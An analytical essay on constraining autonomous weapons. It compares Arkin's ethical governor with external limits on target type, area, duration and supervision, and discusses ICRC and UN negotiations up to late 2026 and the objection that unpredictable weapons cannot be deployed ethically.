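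Lucas is closer to Arkin than his remark about ethics suggests. One of his eleven proposed precepts is a modified "Arkin test", which a robot passes if it complies with the law and the rules of engagement at least as reliably as people do in similar circumstances. If the robot is expected to comply better than people do and also to lower the risk to its own side's troops, Lucas considers using it morally required. He does not mind whether the robot passes by using an ethical governor, a simple boundary check or both.

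Lucas also addresses the human error rate missing from Arkin's evidence. Before testing a robot, he says, its developers must establish numerical benchmarks for human performance under the conditions of intended use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers at a certain kind of checkpoint wrongly open fire in 2 of every 1,000 encounters. To show with 95% confidence that a robot does no worse, testers would need about 1,500 realistic trials in a row without a wrongful shot, since 0.998^1500 ≈ 0.05. The trials would also have to reproduce the conditions in which the army means to use the robot. External limits make this more practical because they narrow the range of conditions to test. A robot that guards one fenced depot, for example, needs testing in far fewer conditions than one that may go anywhere.

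Another precept forbids delegating the decision to attack solely to a machine without human oversight. This can conflict with the Arkin test. A robot might keep troops out of danger and obey the law better than they do, but only when unsupervised, because its supervisors intervene late and often wrongly. The test would then make it a duty to use the robot unsupervised, which the precept forbids. Lucas doesn't rank the two. A commander who sets the mission and its limits might count as providing oversight, but then the precept would rule out very little.

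Lucas opposes a treaty banning autonomous weapons because he thinks states with little regard for the law would ignore it. He prefers "soft law", meaning standards that professionals agree on and codify for themselves. Under his proposal, everyone who develops, buys or uses military robots would attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the standards and sign a copy of them. But a government that would ignore a treaty seems unlikely to follow these standards either.

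### Duties for the people who deploy robots

Lucas says that people, not machines, are accountable. The engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods go further and treat the people and the robot as a single system that has to be safe as a whole. Murphy works on rescue robots. In *Beyond Asimov* (2009), a note on the website of her research centre, CRASAR, she pointed out that these robots have operators behind them and other people, such as survivors, in front of them.

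She and Woods object that Asimov's First Law makes the robot responsible for safety. In law a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods therefore rewrote the Three Laws in 2009, in substance as follows:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
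2. A robot must respond to people as their roles require.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the first two laws.

In a summary reproduced in the Moral Machines blog post *Beyond Asimov* (2009), the proposers of the new laws call Asimov's laws "robot-centric" and their own "human-centered". For an armed robot, the new first law would cover the operator's training, the radio link and the orders as well as the weapon. A reliable weapon can still be part of an unsafe system if one tired operator has to watch twelve such weapons.

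Asimov's second law would let an enemy soldier order a robot to put down its weapon. Murphy and Woods's version corrects this by letting the robot ignore a hacker and refer an order that exceeds the speaker's authority to a superior. Their third law concerns handovers of control. A weapon that runs by itself for an hour and then gives its operator three seconds to decide has transferred control badly, even if the operator formally had the last word.

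Murphy and Woods argue that surprise is no excuse for designers, who may be unable to predict a particular disturbance but can be nearly certain that some disturbance will occur, and should prepare for it. Murphy and Woods recommend simple measures that require no moral reasoning, such as having the robot return home when it loses its signal, stop moving when it loses its satellite position, and carry a recorder so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

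*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that these laws, like Asimov's, still assume that a robot can make moral decisions. That seems wrong about the first law, which addresses only people, but it has some force against the second. Checking a code can be enough to recognise an authorised operator, but not to recognise the role of an enemy soldier who is trying to surrender, since he has no code to send.

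### Let machines target machines

John Canning, an engineer with the US Navy, proposed a limit that avoids most questions about people's roles. Robots could attack enemy weapons on their own authority but would need a human operator's permission to target a person. The Register (2007) quoted his slogan, "Let machines target other machines", and its counterpart, "let men target men". He argued partly from precedent, since armed forces had already let various automatic systems destroy machines.

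Slides for the American defence industry association NDIA described a robot that would first use non-lethal means to persuade enemy soldiers to abandon their weapons, then destroy the weapons. If this worked, an army could disarm its enemy without killing anyone. The robot would not have to recognise surrender to spare a tank crew that climbed out and walked away, because it would have no authority to attack people on foot.

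This also makes identification easier. It is easier to tell from a silhouette whether a tank is a lawful target than whether a man is. However, a tank crew that misses the warning dies inside the tank, even if the robot was aiming only at the vehicle. With small arms, the weapon can hardly be targeted separately from the person, because a shot at a rifle is also a shot at whoever is holding it. In his talk, Lucas said that engineers could design robots to detect AK-47s, and that such a robot should then follow the rules of engagement like a newly recruited private. But detecting the rifle doesn't establish whether the man carrying it is a fighter, a policeman or a shepherd. Canning's slides raise similar problems, such as how to tell a cruise ship from a warship, or people who are merely angry from a determined enemy.

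His rule therefore works well against large weapons that stand apart from people, and best against uncrewed ones. An army fighting men with rifles would gain little from it.

### What each limit prevents and what it costs

An invented case shows how the main limits differ. A loitering weapon hunts mobile missile launchers in open country, where some civilian lorries look like launchers to its sensors. Suppose that each hour, in each square kilometre, an average of 0.02 such lorries and 0.005 launchers pass through. The expected number of each that the weapon meets is

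rate × area × time

Suppose the commander could also restrict the weapon to vehicles that emit a military radar signal. Suppose too that half the launchers emit one, but only one lorry in a hundred emits anything the weapon could mistake for it.

| Limit on the weapon | Lorries it would attack | Launchers it would attack | Lorries per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for 2 hours | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
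| 5 km² for 2 hours | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 5 km² for 1 hour | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4 |
| 10 km² for 2 hours, radar emitters only | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

If a weapon often confuses its targets with civilian objects, limiting where and for how long it operates reduces its mistakes and successes by the same factor, so four of every five attacks would still hit a lorry. Restricting the type of target makes each attack more likely to be right.

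Limits on the type of target therefore provide much of the control over weapons like Harpy. They keep these weapons from attacking whole classes of things, such as people or ordinary vehicles. But the enemy can avoid attack by moving outside the permitted class, for example by switching off a radar or mounting a machine gun on a pickup truck. The attacker still gains something if the radar stays off, because it can't guide missiles, but gains nothing when the gun is on a truck.

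An area limit keeps the weapon within a defined piece of ground, which a person can check for hospitals and schools before the mission. The calculation above assumed lorries were equally common everywhere, but a commander can also improve the ratio by choosing an area around a closed military road rather than a public one. However, targets can leave the area, as the rival submarine did. The limit also works only while the robot can determine its position, so jamming or false satellite signals can defeat it unless the robot stops when its position becomes doubtful.

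A limit on how long the weapon may operate prevents it from acting on old information. If a reconnaissance drone finds a road empty at noon, the road is probably still empty at 12.10, but it may not be by 18.00. A short mission can therefore improve the ratio of right attacks to wrong ones when somebody has just checked the area. However, the army needs more flights and loses the weapon's ability to wait for hours until a target appears.

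A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a fault that nobody has discovered. A missile with a single warhead has this limit built in, but if a hundred drones run the same software and it mistakes a type of school bus for a troop carrier, all of them may make the same mistake. A cap of five attacks, followed by a human check, would stop the error from spreading. But a cap could be disastrous in defence against a mass attack. If a ship's gun may fire at only ten targets and twenty missiles arrive, ten get through unless somebody lifts the cap in time.

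Barring the weapon from places where civilians are present greatly reduces the need to tell civilians from combatants, but civilians can enter the permitted area quickly. If the nearest civilians are 5 km from its edge, a person walking at 5 km/h arrives in an hour, and a car at 60 km/h arrives in five minutes. The weapon's permission to attack should expire before civilians could arrive, unless somebody keeps watching the approaches. The restriction also greatly limits the weapon's military use, because much fighting takes place in towns.

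Human supervision can catch mistakes that the other limits allow. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman cite Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles or rockets, as automatic weapons that human operators can override. The supervisor needs information, time and a working link, and these needs restrict how fast or how far away the weapon can operate. People also make many mistakes. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. A supervisor looking at the same poor image as the robot may well approve the same wrong attack.

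The last limit is a means to abort. An operator who sees a bus enter the area can call off the attack if the command arrives in time. But the command needs a communications link, and armies want autonomy partly because enemies jam links. A timer needs no signal because it disarms the weapon at a set moment, but it can't respond to the bus. Designers can combine the two so that the weapon accepts a command while the link works and disarms itself soon after the link fails. An enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming the link.

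### The limits in policy and negotiations

The International Committee of the Red Cross combined most of these limits in a single proposal in May 2021. It called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons. The second ban is stricter than Canning's rule about people only in that it would be a legal ban. It wouldn't cover a weapon that waits for a human to choose the person, because such a weapon isn't autonomous in the sense used here.

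For the remaining autonomous weapons, the Red Cross proposed four kinds of restriction:

- on types of target, for example by allowing only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks
- on the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement over a specific attack
- on situations of use, for example by allowing only those where no civilians or civilian objects are present
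- on the relationship between people and machine, to ensure effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation

Limiting the weapon to objects that are military "by nature" excludes many lawful targets. An ordinary house becomes a military objective when soldiers use it as a command post, but only its use distinguishes it from the house next door. The Red Cross would leave the judgement about use to a person.

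American policy, Directive 3000.09, allows more. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify how much is appropriate. It does set external limits. Weapons must keep to their intended time and area, and supervised defences can skip senior review only if they target materiel. The second limit uses Canning's line between machines and people, but only as a condition for easier approval. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons that target people. It doesn't ban lethal autonomy in general either, although Lucas, according to the summary of his 2013 talk, said that Pentagon guidelines allowed a robot to be autonomous or lethal but not both. It sets no general cap on the number of attacks. The review that the White House ordered in 2026 could change any of this.

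The Pentagon also has ethical principles for artificial intelligence, which the 2023 version of the directive applies to weapons. *Taming the Killer Robot* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Despite their name, the principles as listed do not describe something like Arkin's governor. "Responsible" refers to the judgement and care of the department's personnel. "Governable" means that people have a means to abort, because they can neutralise a system that starts to behave in unintended ways.

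The UN expert group moved towards similar limits in its 2023 report, which the participating states adopted by consensus. The group called for operator training and for limits on the types of target a weapon can engage and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. From 2024, it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised between sessions. *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* (Digital Watch, 2026) describes the group's mandate as formulating elements of an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", so the text could become a treaty or a political declaration. A draft of May 2025 required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In January 2026, the chair showed observer states and organisations further changes, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026).

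Campaigners were dissatisfied with the final report the group adopted in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, and that the Geneva organization Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations.

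Larger majorities formed at the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters don't bind states. In 2025, 156 states voted in its First Committee for resolution L.41, which called on the expert group's parent body to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By October 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), 163 states supported a First Committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument.

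That parent body is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, so one state can block 127 others. At its 2021 review conference, opposition from the United States, Japan and others stopped any move towards binding rules, as The Japan Times (2021) reported. At the next one, in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel. It adds that Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

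The conference ended on 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), and to recommend whether that accord should become a binding protocol. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its 2021 demands nearly unchanged. It called for a ban on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest.

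None of these policies and proposals requires a weapon to reason about ethics. They leave the judgement to commanders, operators and designers, and the Red Cross says that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. An army could add Arkin's governor to a weapon that met all the limits, but no government would require it. The states at the UN disagree mainly about how strict the limits should be and whether they should be binding. So far, the international limits are mostly recommendations, and the American ones are a department's internal policy, which it can rewrite.

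### Too tight to be useful, too fixed to be safe

Critics of external limits say that a weapon confined tightly enough to be safe may no longer be worth having. Armies want autonomous weapons because they are fast, work without a radio link and let a few people operate many machines. Some weapons keep these benefits under tight limits. A ship's missile defence can be fast and supervised, and Harpy needs no link because few civilian objects resemble its target. The objection is much stronger for a robot that hunts fighters in a town. Limiting the robot to areas without civilians would keep it out of the town, and a ban on targeting people would prevent it from attacking the fighters. If the robot also had to be supervised, an enemy could stop it from operating by jamming its radio link.

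Lucas could accept that result and hold that a robot should stay out of towns until it passes the test for them. Arkin's comparison with soldiers counts against this, because soldiers will fight in the town anyway, and if a robot would kill fewer civilians than they do, keeping it out means more civilians die. This is a serious objection, but nobody has measured whether robots would kill fewer civilians in towns. Without that evidence, it is unknown how many deaths the limits would prevent or how many lives the robots would have saved.

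Armies may also loosen limits during a war. An army whose drones keep turning back a kilometre short of the enemy has an obvious reason to enlarge the area where they are allowed to operate, and changing a setting takes less time than designing a new weapon. The V2U, which uses AI to attack after jamming has cut its link, shows what wartime pressure can produce. Binding rules would make such changes harder, and if the weapon had been tested at its original settings, a commander would at least know that nobody had shown it to be safe at the new ones.

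Even when an army keeps to its limits, conditions inside the permitted area can change after a commander has made a reasonable judgement about them. A family may drive into an area that looked empty from a drone. Enemy troops may enter it with civilian prisoners in their vehicles, or park a launcher next to a clinic that the planners missed. Soldiers may also arrive there to surrender. A weapon restricted to vehicles would not attack a man walking with his hands up, but it would still destroy a tank whose crew was waving a white flag from the hatch.

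People can respond by shortening the mission or by keeping a second drone overhead to watch for changes, which again requires a link. They can also add another simple limit, such as making the weapon hold fire whenever its sensors detect a person on foot within 200 metres of the target. The weapon wouldn't need to identify the person, because people would have decided beforehand that anyone on foot nearby was reason enough to wait. This would protect the family once they left their car, but not while they were inside it. The enemy could also protect every launcher by posting a sentry beside it. To prevent that, designers would have to make the robot distinguish sentries from bystanders. Each such exception would make the robot depend more on the judgements about people that external limits were meant to avoid.

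Problems of this kind arise even at sea, where Lucas found his easy case. *When robots rule the waves*, which he later wrote with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, lists distinction, proportionality and seafarers' duties to people lost at sea among the possible barriers to using armed naval robots in at least some roles. A boundary and a target list can stop a robot from attacking a lifeboat but can't make it search for survivors after it has sunk a ship, so the people who sent it would have to arrange a rescue by other means.

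## The objection that unpredictable weapons cannot be deployed ethically

Arkin and Lucas disagree about where a robot's restraint should come from, but both assume that people can predict fairly well what the robot will do. Other critics doubt this and argue that it is wrong to switch on an autonomous weapon without being able to tell whom it will harm, even if the weapon contains a governor or is confined to a set area.

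The argument has two premises:

1. The foresight requirement: people may deploy a weapon only if they can foresee, within bounds, whom it will harm.
2. The unpredictability claim: people who deploy autonomous weapons cannot foresee this.

If both claims are true, nobody may deploy an autonomous weapon. That conclusion depends largely on how tight the bounds must be and whether the unpredictability claim applies to every autonomous weapon or only some.

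### How much a commander has to foresee

The law gives the foresight requirement some support. A commander who has no idea whom a weapon will harm can't judge proportionality, because he has no expected harm to weigh. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also forbids attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires.

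The objection is also moral, because a commander who launches a weapon without knowing whom it will kill is gambling with other people's lives. Even if he accepts the blame in advance, he can't accept the deaths on the victims' behalf. This applies to some degree to enemy soldiers too. They are lawful targets, but arguably that status permits an enemy only to kill them deliberately for a military purpose, not to release a weapon over them without knowing what it will do. The gamble is much easier to defend if the weapon can damage only equipment.

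If the requirement demanded certainty, it would forbid artillery, because a gunner can't say exactly where a particular shell will land. But he knows from earlier firing how likely shells are to land at various distances from the point he aims at, and he can find out who is in the area where they might land. The objection is much stronger against a commander whose drone made no mistakes in 200 trials on a desert range and who now wants to send it over a town in the rain, because he doesn't know the odds of a mistake there.

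Even someone who cares only about the number of deaths cannot drop the requirement of predictability altogether. If robots kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, as Arkin hopes, perhaps it doesn't matter that nobody can say beforehand which civilians will die. But Arkin's argument still requires an estimate of how likely robots are to kill civilians, because without one nobody can know that they will kill fewer.

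### Systems too complex to test

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, put a broad version of the objection to the UN's expert meeting in April 2016. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016) describes autonomous weapons as "complex adaptive systems", which have many interacting parts and adjust to their surroundings. Such systems usually do what people expect but occasionally don't, and at a tipping point they can reorganise into a quite different pattern of behaviour.

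Wallach lists five reasons why unpredictable weapons fail. People make mistakes, and designs have flaws. Some disasters are "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for cases where nobody does anything wrong. People also misjudge how likely a rare event is, or fail to think of it at all. He concludes that even a low-risk autonomous weapon will occasionally kill noncombatants, start a conflict or escalate one.

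This proves little on its own, because rifles and guided bombs also occasionally kill noncombatants. Wallach's point about testing distinguishes autonomous weapons more clearly. He thinks that only exhaustive testing could reveal whether a complex adaptive system will misbehave, and that such testing is very expensive at best and often impossible. Every repair or new feature can also change the system's behaviour in ways that only more testing would reveal, and he doubts that any military could afford to keep retesting.

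Suppose, for illustration, that a scene can vary in twenty ways with two possibilities each, such as day or night, wet or dry, smoke or no smoke. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Testing each once, at one trial a minute, would take about two years, and a software update might mean starting again. In practice, testers would try a sample of the combinations. They could estimate roughly how often the weapon fails, but they might miss a failure that occurs in only a few combinations, and an enemy or an unusual battlefield may produce exactly those.

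Wallach also doesn't expect better software to solve the problem. He thinks more autonomy, intelligence and learning can make a system more accurate at certain tasks while making its overall behaviour less predictable. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that some other moral objections fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones, but he finds autonomous weapons "currently problematic" because they are unpredictable. On his view, the objection might not apply to a sufficiently predictable weapon.

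How much unpredictability is tolerable depends partly on what the weapon fires. Wallach uses the common definition of risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its consequences. By that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of a fault might be acceptable in a machine gun but not in a submarine with nuclear missiles. He asked states for a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions, so even he qualifies the unpredictability claim.

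A weapon can also be unpredictable without failing. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how far one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and they note that correct outcomes can be unpredictable as well as incorrect ones. For example, a drone might find and destroy an enemy headquarters that its operators didn't know about, next to a school. Nobody would have weighed the danger to the children, because nobody knew there would be an attack there. Better target recognition wouldn't have prevented this, because the drone identified the target correctly.

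### Not knowing when, and not knowing what

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that predictability matters because it connects what a person intends with what the weapon eventually does. Someone activating an autonomous weapon chooses only a target profile, an area and a period, rather than the specific target, place and time they would choose when firing an ordinary weapon.

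Even a weapon that works perfectly leaves its user uncertain about the particular attack, so in one sense every autonomous weapon is unpredictable. But ignorance about the time and place of an attack is different from ignorance about the kind of thing the weapon will hit:

| Weapon | Where it strikes | When | What it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile aimed at a chosen building | Known | Known | Known |
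| Anti-personnel landmine | Known | Unknown, possibly years later | Whoever steps on it |
| Harpy | Somewhere in its search area | Some time during its flight | A radar transmitter |
| Drone that has learned to recognise tanks from photographs | Somewhere in its search area | Some time during its flight | Whatever its software classifies as a tank |

Harpy's crew doesn't know when or where the weapon will dive, but they know a lot about what it will hit. If they have good reason to think that every transmitter of the right kind in the area is military, they can judge beforehand whether the attack will distinguish military from civilian targets. A soldier who lays a landmine knows exactly where it is, but not whether it will kill a combatant or a civilian.

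Not knowing when or where a weapon will strike is dangerous mainly because something that should not be attacked may come within its range. The ICRC notes that a ten-minute flight leaves much less uncertainty than two days of loitering, and a mine with no self-destruct mechanism leaves the most, because it can wait indefinitely. Commanders can reduce this uncertainty with the limits on area and duration that Lucas and the ICRC favour. Those limits help much less with the tank-recognising drone, because commanders still wouldn't know what its software would identify as a tank.

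The ICRC also worries that, even when nothing goes wrong and each attack is lawful, the user has not formed an intention about each one. How serious this is depends on what a person has to intend. If the user must intend to destroy a particular vehicle, every autonomous weapon fails the requirement, including Harpy and a ship's missile defence. Both may meet it if a broader intention is enough, such as destroying any enemy radar in this area today. The ICRC doesn't say exactly how specific the intention must be, but it asks for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between intent and consequences. It accepts that some autonomy may be compatible with this, though perhaps not in weapons that target people.

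The report also grants that foresight isn't enough. Even if a weapon very predictably attacked only combatants, the ICRC would still have concerns about human dignity and about leaving such decisions to a machine. Critics who share those concerns need an argument that also applies to a perfectly predictable weapon.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

A weapon can follow a simple rule perfectly and still surprise its user because of what it encounters in an open environment. The ICRC contrasts a populated area with the deep sea, where there is little that an anti-submarine weapon could confuse with a submarine. The predictability of a weapon can therefore change with its surroundings, even if its software stays the same.

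Learned behaviour is a separate problem. If a programmer writes "attack transmitters on these frequencies", another programmer can read the rule and predict how the weapon will respond to a given signal. A neural network trained on photographs stores what it has learned as a very large number of numerical settings, and nobody can read a rule from them. If most of the tanks in the training photographs stood in snow, the network may have learned partly to recognise snow, and its designers may not find out until it attacks another kind of vehicle in snow.

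Most of this learning takes place before deployment, and engineers can freeze the result and test it. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is much harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* argues that designers can't foresee what a learning machine will do without knowing what it has learned, and they can't control or predict what it will experience after it leaves them. The ICRC calls such a weapon inherently unpredictable and adds that checks made before deployment mean little if the system keeps changing. Wallach calls it foolhardy to deploy systems that can alter their own programming.

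Two predictable systems can also behave unpredictably together. Suppose two rival navies each send out an autonomous patrol boat. Each boat speeds towards unknown vessels to identify them, and each treats a vessel closing at high speed as an attacker. Both rules are reasonable, and each navy has tested its own boat. When the boats meet, each speeds towards the other, classifies it as an attacker, and opens fire. Neither navy could have tested the combination, because neither would show the other its software. The ICRC compares such interactions to "flash crashes" in financial markets. Automated trading systems have caused these crashes in ways that the traders overseeing them couldn't predict, and too quickly for anyone to prevent.

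The enemy also looks for whatever the designers failed to foresee. He can build decoys, broadcast false satellite signals or hack the weapon. Researchers have caused image classifiers to mislabel images with high confidence by making changes too slight for people to notice. Deception makes an error rate from ordinary testing hard to rely on, because an enemy can make the conditions that confuse a weapon more common, which doesn't happen with natural hazards such as rain. If he discovers that a certain pattern of paint confuses the weapon, he will use it as widely as he can.

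Armies want some unpredictability. A drone that always approaches from the same direction is easy to shoot down, so its designers may have it choose at random among four routes. The commander won't know which route it will take, but she can check all four for civilians beforehand. This is harmless as long as the drone randomizes only its route and not its choice of target. It is riskier if the drone invents its own routes and tactics, because she can no longer list the possibilities.

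### Soldiers are unpredictable too

Armies send soldiers into battle even though nobody can examine a soldier's brain and work out what he will do under fire, and few people think this unpredictability alone makes it wrong. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, compares unpredictable weapons to soldiers and combat dogs. Both soldiers and dogs are opaque, meaning that nobody can see how they reach a decision, but they can still be highly reliable.

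This argument refutes a strict version of the foresight requirement. If commanders had to understand the inner workings of everything they send into battle, or be certain what it would do, they couldn't use soldiers. The argument also shows that opacity alone doesn't make a weapon unacceptable, because people can learn how a weapon is likely to behave from its record without understanding how it works.

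But the reply doesn't show that anyone knows how likely a particular robot is to go wrong. Officers have long experience of how soldiers go wrong, and they know to worry about a platoon that is exhausted or has just lost one of its members. A machine can fail in ways that no person would, and its commander may have no comparable warning signs.

Soldiers also differ from one another, whereas drones may run identical software. Suppose each of fifty soldiers on a mission has an independent 2% chance of making one wrongful attack. On average there will be one wrongful attack per mission, and only about 2% of missions will have four or more. Now suppose fifty drones share a fault that makes every drone carry out one wrongful attack in 2% of missions. The average is the same, but each of those missions has fifty wrongful attacks. Real soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent, since a bad order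 or a desire for revenge can spread through a platoon. Still, a commander could reasonably accept the soldiers' unpredictability and refuse the drones'.

### Foreseeing the outcome without the movements

Another reply is that commanders need to foresee only the outcome, not each movement that leads to it. This reply accepts the foresight requirement but denies that autonomous weapons fail to meet it.

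In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. This need not defeat the reply, because people may still be able to predict something about the outcome. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict with some confidence that the grandmaster will win. Yampolskiy's claim also concerns machines that are smarter than people, which Harpy is not.

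The distinction works well for some weapons. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench and operates only there, for a short time. The attacker doesn't know which soldier the system will shoot first, but artillery crews who shell a trench don't know whom they will hit either. If the trench contains only enemy soldiers, the order in which the system shoots them hardly matters for distinguishing soldiers from civilians, although a soldier who tries to surrender may still die. The random choice among four routes is harmless for the same reason.

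The chess comparison leaves out the losses along the way, which matter in war because they may be people. A commander who can predict only that a drone will destroy a launcher hasn't foreseen enough if the drone might go through a crowded market to reach it. The predicted outcome has to include everyone harmed on the way, and the more freely a weapon chooses its methods, the more predicting that outcome requires predicting its movements. So the reply answers the objection that nobody knows when or where the weapon will strike, provided that people have checked every place it might reach. It does little to answer the objection that nobody knows what a learned classifier will mistake for a target.

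### Reliable for which task, and in whose hands

The article in *Ethik und Militär* mainly disputes the word "all". It argues that a weapon has no single level of reliability, so the useful question is whether it is reliable for a given task when a given person uses it. Even a rifle has no general probability of jamming. It jams more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory, and less often if the marine who carries it keeps the sand out.

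Predictability also depends on who is predicting. A dog's owner can often tell what it will do when a stranger can't, and an engineer can predict a complicated machine that baffles other people. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio emissions, generally head for the strongest source they detect and can't distinguish a civilian transmitter from a military one. A missile fired where both are present may well destroy the civilian transmitter. The article calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the person who used the missile in the wrong place.

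*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) applies the same idea to law. The legal question is whether a system is predictable enough "for a particular mission", and less predictable systems can lawfully be used on fewer missions. In the main example, an army wants to destroy a command centre in a city where five to ten civilians work. The target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everybody in the building and might harm people in the offices next door. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them, but would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

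The article concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too. The army may even have a duty to choose the drone, because the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm. Some readers will object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone aims at her. The article replies that each attack, taken as a whole, is directed at the command centre, and that a bomb can't distinguish between people at all. Whether or not that reply succeeds, the objection concerns distinction rather than predictability, since the army foresaw the cleaner's death.

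The comparison favours the drone only because the army knows that it will probably kill three to five civilians, and the army can know this only if someone has observed the drone in similar buildings. If the staff carry tools that are new to the software, the estimate may be wrong without anyone realising. The bomb's worst case is easier to bound because its blast has a limited range, whereas the drone can leave the building if its geographical limit fails.

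The reply succeeds against a verdict on all autonomous weapons. It would be odd to forbid Harpy over open country because another weapon might misbehave in a town. But the reply also requires armies to establish reliability separately for each kind of mission and user, and Wallach doubts that they can do this for complex systems. The reply is weakest for a weapon that keeps learning after its tests. An owner can predict a familiar dog because it stays much the same from day to day, but nobody has had time to become familiar with a weapon that has just changed its own software.

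### Whether a principle makes behaviour easier to predict

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, argue that a machine may behave more predictably in new situations if an ethical principle built into it drives its behaviour. Of the replies to the unpredictability objection, this is the most favourable to Arkin.

Suppose a robot has a list of things it must not attack, including hospitals and ambulances, and it encounters a farm cart full of wounded soldiers. Carts are not on the list, so the operators may not know what the robot will do. If the robot instead acts on the principle that it must not attack people who are wounded and no longer fighting, the operators can apply the same principle and predict that it will hold fire, even if nobody thought of carts when building it.

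Asimov's "Runaround" supports the Andersons up to a point. Nobody foresaw that Speedy would circle, but Powell knew the robot's laws, so he correctly predicted that it would rescue him if he risked his life. If the robot had only learned its behaviour from examples, he might have had no reason to expect a rescue.

Like Arkin's governor, this approach depends on the robot recognising the situation correctly, so it helps with surprising decisions but not with surprising perceptions or an enemy who deceives the sensors. People must also be able to read the principle. If the robot has learned it from examples and stored it in a neural network, they must again guess what it learned.

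### Language models

Learned behaviour is even harder to foresee in large language models, because they can respond to almost any situation with almost any text. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which measures legal and moral risks when such models make military decisions, calls their outputs inherently unpredictable. The models often invent facts and find patterns where none exist, particularly after training on noisy or biased data, in long exchanges or under unfamiliar conditions. The paper is concerned with systems that advise commanders, but if a weapon acted on the same outputs by itself, nobody would have a chance to catch the mistake.

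The same paper accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem, though how much probably depends on the task. If a model only has to label an image as "tank" or "not tank", testers can count its mistakes under stated conditions, as they would for any other classifier. But a model that plans an attack over a long exchange of messages could produce an enormous number of different plans, and even deciding which are mistakes may require a lawyer and an experienced officer.

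## How internal rules and external limits differ

Whether a constraint is part of the robot does not settle whether it is an internal rule or an external limit. Arkin and his colleagues call the governor in their design a "bolt-on component". It intercepts proposed attacks before they reach the weapons, so it acts only on the robot's outward behaviour. One of its rules forbids attacks on enemy units outside the mission boundaries, which is the kind of limit Lucas favours. A boundary enforced without a governor usually runs on the robot's own computer too.

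The stage at which the software applies a constraint doesn't show whether the robot is making an ethical judgement either. *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (Slocombe and Dennis, 2021), which compares real governors with the one in Martha Wells's Murderbot stories, distinguishes three stages at which a governor could step in. It could stop a machine from conceiving of a forbidden action (treating it as a possible solution), from desiring it (treating it as the preferred solution), or only from performing it. Arkin's governor works at the last stage, but a geographic limit could work at any of them. A route planner might never generate routes outside the permitted area, or generate them and rank them last, or generate them freely while a lock keeps the weapon from firing whenever the aircraft strays. The stage does affect how easily somebody could remove or hack the constraint.

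### What the robot has to work out

One way to distinguish internal rules from external limits is by what the robot must establish before it can apply them. The robot needs its own position and the target's to obey an external limit such as "no attacks outside this box". To obey an internal rule such as "no attacks on people who are surrendering", it has to recognise a surrender, which depends on what a person means by raising his hands or dropping a rifle.

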